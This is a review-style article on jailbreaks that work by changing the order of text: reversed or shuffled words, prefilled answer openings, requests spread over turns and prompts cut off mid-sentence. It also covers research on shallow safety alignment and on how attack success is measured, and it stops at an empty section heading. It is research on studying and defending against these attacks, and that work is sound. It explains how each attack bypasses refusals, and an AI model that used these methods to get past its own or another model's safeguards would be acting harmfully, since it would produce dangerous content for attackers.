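# Attacks on language models through the order of text, and the defences against them

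## How the order of text can affect a model's refusals

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training it on a very large body of writing, its developers give it *safety training*, which teaches it to decline requests for harmful material. An answer in which the model declines is a *refusal*, and an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse is a *jailbreak*. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance by translating it or placing it in a story. Others leave the material mostly unchanged but alter its order. In these, the attacker shuffles the words, moves the request to another part of a longer text, writes the first words of the model's answer, or spreads the request over several messages.

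Some of these changes may affect a language model because of the way it processes text, even though they look cosmetic to a human reader.

### How a model reads and writes a conversation

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck gives the example of the Llama 3 tokenizer, which cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and combines these with information about the token's position. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same tokens and differ only in the tokens' positions.

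These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets every token draw on other tokens. For the token at position *t*, the model computes a weight for each position up to *t*, makes the weights add up to one, and updates the token's numbers with the weighted sum. In most chat models, a token therefore can't draw on anything that follows it, so the order of the text affects what the model computes. If a question comes before a long document, the numbers for the document's tokens already reflect the question. If it comes after, the model has to connect the two when it gets to the question.

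Writing works in the same direction. An *autoregressive* model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on all the text before it, so that the probability of an answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every token the model writes becomes part of the text that determines the next one. (Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens across the whole text over several steps, do not have to go from left to right.)

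A language model processes a chat as one long text. With or without chat training, these models "continue a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Software writes out the messages in order, with markers showing where each one begins and who sent it. A *system* message, usually at the start, holds the developer's directions; *user* messages come from the person asking; *assistant* messages come from the model. When it is the model's turn, the software typically adds a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Language models have no special built-in handling for these roles, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*. A model learns in training to treat system messages differently from user messages, so it may fail to do so when the text is arranged in an unusual way.

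Refusals also have a typical arrangement. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the example answers that developers use for safety training consist of a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. When the stock statement comes first, the refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. Researchers who use the term *shallow alignment* argue that safety training mainly changes those tokens.

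Researchers knew that language models were sensitive to the order of text before anyone used this for attacks. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled examples of a task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new case to label. They tested all 24 possible orders of the examples. Depending on the order, the same model's accuracy could range from near 50%, no better than guessing, to more than 85%. Bad orders mostly made the model give one label far too often. Adding more examples did not remove the problem. Larger models varied less on film reviews, but when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, even the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of about 7 points across runs. An order that worked well for one model could also fail for another. One order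 gave 88.7% accuracy in one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% in the next size down. *Order Matters* (2025) still reported that universally good orders are hard to identify. None of this work concerns refusals, and the models in the 2021 experiment were not safety-trained chat assistants, but it shows that order alone can change what a model does with identical content.

### Four places where the order can change

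Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines *black-box* access as control of only the input prompt, with no access to the model's weights, system prompt or internal mechanisms. *White-box* access includes the weights. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in between, where the attacker can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Greater access mostly helps an attacker find an arrangement of text that works, and using that arrangement often requires less access than finding it.

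An attacker can reorder the words within a request, so that "Write a short poem about the harbour at night" becomes "night at harbour the about poem short a write". A capable model can often recover the original sentence, perhaps with an added instruction to do so. Anyone who can type into a chat window can do this.

Someone who writes a whole prompt decides where each passage goes. A traveller who pastes in a forty-page city guide and wants to know which museums open on Mondays can put the question before the guide, after it or in the middle. Many applications, though, assemble the prompt from web pages, e-mails or search results, and an outsider may control the contents of a single document but not its position in the prompt.

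Developers call writing the opening of a model's answer *prefilling*. In an example from the documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the conversation ends with an unfinished assistant message, "Hello, my name is", and the model continues with its name and an offer of help. An attacker can use prefilling only if they can write in the assistant's turn. People who run an open-weight model on their own machine always can, developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) can if the provider allows it, and visitors to an ordinary chat website cannot. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a way to skip preambles or enforce a format. The company seems to have stopped supporting it on at least one later model. A user's forum post of June 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes an error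 message that the model does not support prefilling. The quoted message is unambiguous, but a forum complaint is weak evidence of a company's policy.

**The turns of a conversation.** Someone planning a cheap week of vegetarian dinners can ask for the full menu at once, or can first ask which vegetables are in season, then ask about soups, and only then ask for the menu. Any user can spread a request over several messages like this, but the model writes the replies in between. API users send the earlier messages back with each exchange, as Anthropic explains in its support pages, so they can in principle also edit the history, including what the model supposedly said. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a check that limits this. The API compares the content before each returned record of the model's reasoning with what was there originally, and for accounts created on or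 after 31 August 2026, a mismatch produces an error by default. A developer can still remove the reasoning records, and the request then goes through without them.

Changing how a string splits into tokens is different from reordering its text. "Tokenization" normally becomes "token" and "ization", but it can also be split into "token", "iza" and "tion". The letters stay in the same order and a person sees no difference, but the model receives different input. Geh and colleagues study these alternative splits as a separate kind of attack. Since a tokenizer normally produces one fixed split for a given string, the attacker has to bypass it and give the model tokens directly.

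### Order and framing

*Framing* is the surrounding text that changes what a request appears to be. "List the weak points in this essay" can come from a teacher preparing feedback or a rival preparing an insult, and one sentence of context can make it look like either. Framing can have a very large effect on refusals. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models for fallacious replies to 80 claims under seven framings. GPT-5.5 refused none of the requests when the prompt cast it as a debate coach making examples for students, and practically all of them when the prompt mentioned a political campaign or declared an intent to manipulate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 0.6% of requests under the coach framing and 85.2% under the campaign framing. The other two models, from DeepSeek and xAI, hardly ever refused under any framing. The choice of claim mattered far less than the framing, with average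 refusal rates differing by only 11 percentage points between the most and least refused claims.

Kanke cautions that the framings differ in several ways at once (the role given to the model, the format of the output, whether a target has a name, the stated intent), so the result reflects the structure of the request as a whole and does not isolate a cause. Experiments on order have the same problem, and arguably a worse one, because it is hard to move text without reframing it. A question placed before a document reads as a task to perform on the document, but the same question placed after it may read as part of the document. Scrambled words tend to come with an instruction to unscramble them, which makes the request look like a puzzle. Spreading a request over five messages adds four of the model's own replies to the context. If the refusal rate then falls, the cause may be the order,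 the new appearance of the request, or just the extra text.

To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to keep the words and framing constant and change only the position of the text. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control to study framing. It kept eight pieces of bad financial or sporting advice fixed in wording and order, and presented them either as earlier answers for the model to continue or as document excerpts for it to consult. On a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers to other questions went wrong about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier answers, while several other models showed no gap. The paper measured *emergent misalignment*, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions, so its results don't show how framing affects refusals. For conversations, *SoK* (2026) comes close to isolating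 order by comparing different schedules of messages at a fixed number of turns.

### How researchers count successes

Most of the evidence on these attacks is reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is the harmful goal. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of goals and judge.

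AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a common set of harmful goals for testing attacks. It contains near-duplicates, so later studies often use a subset of 50. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, 18% of them from AdvBench and 55% new. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, so that testers can detect a model or defence that refuses everything.

*Phrase matching*, the judge that takes the least compute, looks for stock expressions of refusal and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. *Model judges* are language models that classify the answer. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless answers. The best model judge, Llama-3-70B with a prompt written for the task, agreed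 in 90.7% of cases and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers.

How far such errors distort a result depends on the true rate, α. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate one should expect to measure is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

If the error rates from JailbreakBench carry over, phrase matching would give a success rate of about 67% for an attack that really works on 10% of requests, and the Llama judge would give about 20%. On JailbreakBench, phrase matching caught 90.9% of the real successes and the Llama judge caught 94.5%.

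Judges err more on some attacks than on others, so their accuracy on one attack may well not carry over to another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching put the attack's mean success rate at 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a model judge put it at 2.7%, the lowest. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. A test with scrambled words is prone to the same mistake, because a model that only puts the words back in order has neither refused nor helped.

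In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) think that inventors of jailbreaks substantially exaggerate how well they work, perhaps more often than not. Their scoring method gives a refusal 0. It rates every other answer from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and from 1 to 5 for convincingness (c), then calculates the score as (s + c − 2)/8. An answer rated 3 on both scores 0.5, which falls just short of a success in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

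An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on another, and many studies count a request as broken if any one of K answers passes the judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1%, that is about 10% after 10 attempts, 60% after 90 and 98% after 392, even though the attack itself has not improved. The increase also depends on how p varies across requests. If half the requests have p = 2% and the other half can never succeed, the average success rate is still 1% for a single attempt, but it reaches only about 42% after 90 attempts, compared with 60% when every request has p = 1%.

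In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method of varying a model's sampling settings and 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure allowed the best of 392 answers per request and the second a single answer. Repeating a harmful request without any attack can also succeed. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the small open model Llama 2 7B, and one answer each produced no successes under any of their judging procedures. After 100 answers each, phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes and the model judge counted half, while an informal reading by hand suggested about 42%. They recommend giving the plain request as many attempts as the attack gets. By this demanding but fair standard, an order attack that tries 100 shuffles of a sentence has to beat 100 repetitions of the original.

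Even when an attack is tried only once, its results need to be compared with the model's answers to the same requests without the attack. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models the same requests with and without eleven known attacks, each in a single message. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. One explanation the researchers consider is that a model may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

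## Measurements of where in an answer refusal happens

The probability of an answer is a product of next-token probabilities, so it is close to zero if any one factor is. Safety training could therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the first factor. If the model almost never begins with "Sure", it almost never writes what would follow "Sure", even if it would readily continue from there. An attacker who supplies the opening removes that factor and leaves the others unchanged.

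Researchers test whether safety training works like this by comparing a safety-trained model with its *base model*, the version that existed before chat and safety training.

### Divergence by position

Give both models the same prompt x and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer. Each model then assigns a probability to every token v that could come next. Call these probabilities a(v) for the safety-trained model and b(v) for the base model. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) at position k is

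KLₖ = Σᵥ a(v) × ln(a(v) / b(v)).

This measure is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as the safety-trained model puts more probability on tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. The usual next step is to average it over all test answers that reach position k, as *SAVeR²* (2026) writes out. The resulting curve is higher at positions where training changed the model's predictions more.

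Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used such a curve to argue that safety training is shallow. They credit several earlier papers with noticing similar patterns, but most later work on *shallow alignment* builds on theirs. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions of the same models. Because safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI, then ran both models in each pair on the same text. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

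Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models presumably learned from ordinary text that a reply usually continues as a refusal once it begins as one. If so, safety training only has to teach the model to begin with a refusal.

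The last step was to prefill the chat models' answers with the first tokens of harmful answers. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. About three quarters of the increase came from the first five tokens, as one would expect if most of the protection is there. But even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the judge (GPT-4) counted 43% of the attempts as failures, so there was some protection in the later tokens too.

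### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's first token leads to a refusal 98% of the time, and that if the answer opens compliantly, each later token has a 0.1% chance of turning it into a refusal. Over 200 later tokens, the chance that a compliant opening turns into a refusal is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

Without an attack, the model complies to the end in 2% × 82%, or about 1.6%, of cases. With a prefilled opening, it does so in 82%. An attacker who can't prefill can ask repeatedly. At 1.6% per attempt, 100 attempts produce at least one fully compliant answer about 80% of the time. Qi and colleagues give this kind of explanation for why attacks that only vary the sampling settings work, like the one by Huang and colleagues.

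The example also shows how a divergence curve can mislead. Suppose the base model refuses at the first token 10% of the time and recovers later with a chance of 0.01% per token. If we count only two outcomes at each position, refusing or not, the divergence is about 2.2 at the first token and 0.0014 at each later one. On a plot, the later values would look like zero. Yet the safety-trained model recovers in 18% of answers and the base model in only 2%. Small differences add up over a long answer, so a low curve at late positions doesn't show that safety training had no effect there.

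### Later confirmations and corrections

Later studies have supported the finding about prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found every recent model it tested vulnerable, with success rates near 100% for most of them when the attacker could use any of the openings in the study. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 23.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B. The two newer models were far more vulnerable than Llama-2-7B-Chat, on which Qi and colleagues had based much of their case.

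The effect of length has been less consistent across studies. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the prefilling test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. The attack succeeded in 81.5% of cases with 10 prefilled tokens, 78.8% with 20 and 68.5% with 40. A longer harmful opening is therefore not always a stronger attack, possibly because the extra text makes it easier for the model to detect that the answer is harmful.

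*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) has evidence that fits this. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal activity at those tokens. The further into the answer they inserted them, the more easily a simple classifier could use that activity to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own last token. A model can thus continue a harmful answer while its internal activity still contains a usable sign of the harm. The strongest reading of "shallow", that nothing about safety survives past the opening, therefore looks wrong, though these measurements don't show whether the sign affects what the model writes.

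The curve also measures more than refusal, because a chat model differs from its base model in many other ways and the divergence includes all of them. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens at which a student model diverged most from the teacher model it was learning from. Only 29.0% belonged to classes related to safety, although these accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest were mostly function words and other matters of style. These percentages don't transfer to the curves of Qi and colleagues, which compare a chat model with its base model, but those curves could contain the same mixture.

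Position and vocabulary are also hard to separate. Refusals tend to start with the same few words, so a high value at the first position could come from the position or from the words that usually appear there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects. For each type of token, it takes the token's average divergence, subtracts the average divergence of the positions where the token appears, and attributes the remainder to the token itself.

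The shape of the curve depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. A different training schedule raised the average suppression for positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The model in *SAVeR²*, which reasons before it answers, keeps a high divergence throughout its answers to harmful requests.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. To isolate the effect of safety training, it compared an aligned and an unaligned model that both use this format. The two differed most around the token where the model decides, and hardly at all after that. Both differed sharply from the base model at the first token because the base model starts answering straight away, so this first-token peak reflects the format of the answer rather than refusal.

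### Why training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward signal grades them, also provides few such examples. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so there is little to penalise later in the answer.

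Bach and colleagues locate the cause in the training process itself. In each step, the training program works out how to adjust the model's parameters (θ) so that the tokens of the example answers become more probable. The adjustment that a token calls for is its *gradient*, and they define its size at position t as

‖∂ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ∂θ‖.

According to them, training concentrates these gradients on early positions for two reasons. Early tokens have less text before them, so the training signal passes through a shorter chain of computations and weakens less. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so the parameters that handle them receive corrections from many positions. Late tokens get a weaker signal, and at those positions the model still behaves like the base model.

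This may be right, but their evidence is correlational. They plot divergence, token counts and attack success, but not the size of gradients during safety training. The divergence on Llama 3.1 8B falls from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones, but that is the pattern they set out to explain. The second reason doesn't concern the quantity they define, since the formula covers the prediction at one position and leaves out corrections from the others.

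Bach and colleagues also count *base-favoured tokens*, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and treat them as a sign of incomplete training. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at early positions and 35 at late ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. If these tokens marked places that training had failed to reach, one would expect more of them late in the answer than early. They attribute the early ones to a contest between old and new preferences. A more basic problem is that each model's probabilities add up to one, so the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

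The paper's best evidence comes from an intervention that lowered the scores of tokens favoured by the base model while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good causal evidence that the leftover preferences of the base model help the attack. It doesn't show how training left those preferences in place, because any training process that ended with the same model would give the same result.

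Qi and colleagues measured gradients by token position while undoing a model's safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and six steps raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens. We would expect this if safety training had already made compliant openings improbable, since the least likely tokens generally produce the largest gradients. The large early gradients could therefore be a result of shallow alignment rather than its cause.

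Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain weak late gradients differently in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so there is little left to learn. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.9 when p = 10% and 0.01 when p = 99%. They prove that if the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token after some position, training on refusals leaves the later positions almost unchanged.

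Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of their assumption. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the base models' probability for the next token climbed steeply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. They acknowledge that this is a "soft" counterpart of their assumption and argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, which can usually continue in many equivalent ways.

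Young (2026) makes a third argument in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, which considers training that penalises the harmfulness of an answer as a whole. He proves that the gradient at a position equals the covariance between the harm expected from there on and the direction that would make the chosen token more likely. If the first sentence of an answer already settles whether the answer is harmful, the expected harm does not vary with later tokens, so the covariance is zero and later tokens provide no training signal.

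All these accounts predict a divergence curve that starts high and falls, so the curve can't distinguish between them, but retraining gives more evidence. When Qi and colleagues added examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer, the divergence at late positions rose considerably, even though they still trained the model token by token from left to right. If that way of training limited learning at late positions whatever the data, new examples should not have helped so easily. The result fits better with the view that the model learns little at late positions from ordinary refusal examples, either because they never show a recovery or because the base model can already predict their late tokens. A cleaner test would record the gradients at each position during safety training, then strengthen the late ones without changing the examples.

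Lyu and colleagues also found a failure that can't be described by counting how many opening tokens are protected. When a short piece of a harmful answer appeared in the text after the model had written part of a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued the harmful answer in more than 75% of cases. The models seem to continue whatever they have most recently begun.

### Refusals at the ends of sentences

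Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, suggest that the end of a sentence is such a point. They gave models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families 210 harmful questions, each in two forms. One form was the complete question, and the other replaced the question mark with a comma and the start of another clause, so that the text broke off mid-sentence. A harmless equivalent would be to ask how to keep basil alive indoors and break off after the first words of a tip.

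The unfinished prompts drew harmful text more often from every safety-trained model. Most refusals appeared only after the model had finished the sentence, and the harmful text mostly came before that point. Kim and colleagues call the number of tokens before the refusal phrase the *refusal distance*. It was longer for unfinished prompts, and longer still when an instruction discouraged the model from ending its sentence. However, that instruction also asked for as long a response as possible, which may explain some of the delay.

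A model judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The study counted every score above 0 as a successful attack, although the judge's instructions said that answers scoring up to 0.2 contained no harmful content. By this measure, the attack succeeded for 26.4% of complete prompts and 38.4% of unfinished ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 13.8% and 25.0%. The gap remained at stricter thresholds, at least until 0.9, where almost no answers counted as successes. Human raters also found a gap. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they counted 24.8% of answers to complete prompts as successes, compared with 47.1% of answers to one type of unfinished prompt.

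The chat format greatly affects how much an unfinished prompt raises the success rate. Without the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 32.9% for complete prompts to 57.9% for unfinished ones. With the markers, it rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%. On Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the gap grew from about 8 points without the markers to 23 with them. The Llama result makes sense if the unfinished prompt acts as a kind of prefilling. Without the markers, the model's first token continues the user's sentence, whereas a marker that opens a new message lets the model start its own sentence, which can be a refusal.

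The wording of an unfinished sentence matters as well as its grammar. Kim and colleagues tried nine types of ending, and the results varied widely. Endings that announced a method or a numbered step had the highest success rates, while hypothetical or corrective endings made the models safer than complete questions did. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of wording and punctuation, because the two changed together.

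Experiments on models' neurons give some support for the role of sentence endings. Kim and colleagues found neurons whose activity rose at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Doubling that activity led to more immediate refusals, though quadrupling it produced unrelated text.

The invented example gave the model the same 0.1% chance of turning back at every token, which would be wrong if sentence endings matter. Suppose instead that the model can turn back only at the end of a sentence, with a 2% chance each time. A 200-token answer made of 20-token sentences then has ten opportunities, and the chance of turning back is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, again about 18%. The chance drops to about 10% with 40-token sentences and to at most 2% if the answer is one long sentence, but a count of early tokens would miss these differences.

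This might also help explain why 40 prefilled tokens worked less well than 10 on Llama 3. A ten-token opening usually stops mid-sentence, whereas a longer one is more likely to contain a place where refusing would be natural. One could test this by keeping the opening's length fixed and varying only whether it stops at the end of a sentence.

A refusal may come too late to prevent harm. When Bach and colleagues prefilled answers to 384 harmful requests on Qwen-3-8B, 145 of the answers contained explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content. Phrase matching could count such an answer as a refusal, while a judge that reads the whole answer would count it as a successful attack. Two studies could therefore report very different success rates for the same answers, depending on whether they score the refusal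 or the content before it.

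## Experiments that reorder the words of a request

If a model refuses mainly through its first few words, it has to recognise a harmful request before it starts to answer. An attacker can try to prevent this by reordering the words of the request. In pretraining, a model learns to make sense of many kinds of text, including typing errors, word games and garbled web pages. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and presumably nearly all of them are ordinary sentences. A model may therefore understand a reordered request without refusing it.

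Reversing the order of the words in "Where can I buy fresh bread" gives "bread fresh buy I can Where", which most readers can still understand. Reversing the letters within each word gives "erehW nac I yub hserf daerb", and reversing the whole string gives "daerb hserf yub I nac erehW". An attack works only if the model recovers the original request from such a string and then complies with it.

### Reversed words and letters

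In *FlipAttack*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested these three kinds of reversal, and a variant of the last one, on eight models. They sent each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench once and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The average success rate was 78.97%. Six models had rates above 85%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.08%) and GPT-4 Turbo (94.04%). The other two were GPT-4o mini (61.92%) and Llama 3.1 405B (27.50%). The best rival method, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, averaged 56.64%.

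The average of 78.97% combines different versions of the attack, because Liu and colleagues chose the kind of reversal, and the amount of help with undoing it, separately for each model. For GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, the help included worked examples that showed parts of the request in their normal order. Reversing the word order, the best single kind of reversal, averaged 65.99%, so about 13 points of the 78.97% come from fitting the attack to the model. The claim that the attack needs only one query also excludes the queries needed to find the best version.

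Word reversal probably did best because it is the easiest to undo, even for weaker models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is also the cleanest test of order, since it hardly changed the average number of tokens in a request (13.9 before, 14.1 after). Reversing the letters raised the average to about 30.7 by breaking familiar words into fragments. The attack can evidently succeed without breaking up words.

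It is less clear how much of the success comes from the reversal, because the scrambled requests came with instructions that discouraged refusal, and none of the sixteen methods in the main comparison combined those instructions with a request in normal order. The instructions don't have to be in the system message. When the researchers moved them to the user's message, the average success rate fell only to 75.84%.

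The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge because models sometimes restore the wrong request. In one failed attack, GPT-4 read a reversed request about breaking into a government database as a question about legal ways to pay less tax, and listed ordinary deductions. Phrase matching would count that answer as a success. On Llama 3.1 405B, the attack's success rate was 84.42% when measured by phrase matching, about three times the rate when measured by the GPT-4 judge.

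Liu and colleagues also ran the attack against five *guard models*, separate classifiers that check text for harmful content. On average, the guard models missed 98.08% of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught the most, about 8%, and two others caught none. The comparison has no figures for the same requests in normal order, so it doesn't show how many detections the reversal prevented.

### Noise on the left

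*FlipAttack* argues that because models read from left to right, noise in a sentence can affect how they process the text after it but not the text before it. According to the paper, reversing a sentence puts noise to the left of each part, so the model fails to detect the harm.

The main evidence is a measurement of *perplexity*, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens, it is

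exp(−(1/n) × Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

The researchers took 100 harmless prompts and added a string of random characters of the same length, either before or after the prompt. Across three language models and four guard models, the average perplexity was 74.75 for the plain prompts, 477.09 with the random characters after the prompt and 815.93 with them before it. Perplexity rose in the same order in all seven models.

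This is weak evidence about understanding. When the noise comes second, the tokens of the prompt have the same probabilities as they would alone, because the model hasn't reached the noise yet. The whole rise from 75 to 477 therefore comes from the noise itself being hard to predict. Moving the noise to the front multiplies the perplexity by a further 1.7, which does suggest that it makes the prompt harder to predict. But a text can be hard to predict and easy to understand. The same paper reports an average perplexity of 49.90 for ordinary harmful requests and 10.46 for the same requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Nobody would conclude that models understand Base64 better than English. (High perplexity does matter for filters that block improbable text.)

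Calling a reversed sentence noisy on the left is also a problem, because reversal doesn't add anything there. In a six-word sentence, the first word has no words to its left and the last has five, whatever the order. Reversal changes which words come before each position and makes the combination unfamiliar.

In a more direct test, the paper had the models restore 200 harmless reversed instructions. The rate at which the restorations matched the originals was 99.54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94.87% for GPT-4 Turbo and 51.75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude could read reversed text almost perfectly, yet the attack succeeded on it 88% of the time, so the attack didn't work because Claude was unable to understand the requests. Llama 3.1 405B had a match rate of 90.46% when given worked examples but rarely complied with the attack, so the ability to restore a request isn't enough to make the attack succeed.

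### Shuffled words and images

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the words of requests to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They argue that these models understand a request about as well when its words are shuffled, but are much less protected against it.

They first tested four models on requests about illegal activities. ChatGPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful and responsive). Shuffling the text raised the average score from 2.48 to 3.32 on LLaVA-NEXT and from 1.65 to 3.38 on InternVL-2. Scores also rose on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the score for shuffled text was the highest of three random shuffles, which would raise it somewhat even if shuffling had no effect. Replacing, inserting or deleting words also raised scores, but by less.

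Zhao and colleagues use this one score to measure both comprehension and safety. A high score requires the model to understand the request and comply with it, so a low score could mean either that the model refused or that it didn't understand. The experiment therefore can't show a gap between the two abilities. They also compared InternVL-2's internal activity on the original and shuffled requests. The activity for the two sets overlapped in the early layers and separated in the later ones. That fits their account, but it would also happen if the later layers were only detecting that the shuffled text was garbled.

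The full attack shuffles the words and four blocks of the accompanying image, sends the result to the model, and has ChatGPT-3.5 score the answer. It repeats this until it succeeds, up to ten times. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 13.40% for the original requests, 28.87% after a single random shuffle and 80.41% with up to ten judged attempts.

The fairest comparison is between one unshuffled attempt and one shuffled attempt, and shuffling roughly doubled the success rate. Much of the further rise could come from repetition, since at least one of ten independent unshuffled attempts, each with a 13.4% chance of success, would succeed 76% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the same calculation for shuffled requests gives 97%, while Zhao and colleagues measured 80%. The experiment also used ChatGPT-3.5's judgments both to decide when to stop and to count successes, so each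 extra attempt added another chance for a failure to be counted as a success.

Some other tests compared different kinds of shuffling, using GPT-4o with up to ten attempts and a shuffled image. With the text left in order, the success rate was 35.05%. It rose to 60.82% when words were shuffled only within groups of three, 70.10% when the groups were reordered as units, and 80.41% when all the words were shuffled. Even small local changes had a large effect, which fits badly with the idea that the attack depends on putting noise to the left of the whole request.

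Shuffling leaves individual words readable, which may limit its success. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded for 47.20% of requests from one benchmark but only 10.27% from another, HADES. The researchers guess that an external filter caught explicit words such as "violence" and "abuse", which are common in HADES requests.

### Concealing a request but leaving it recoverable

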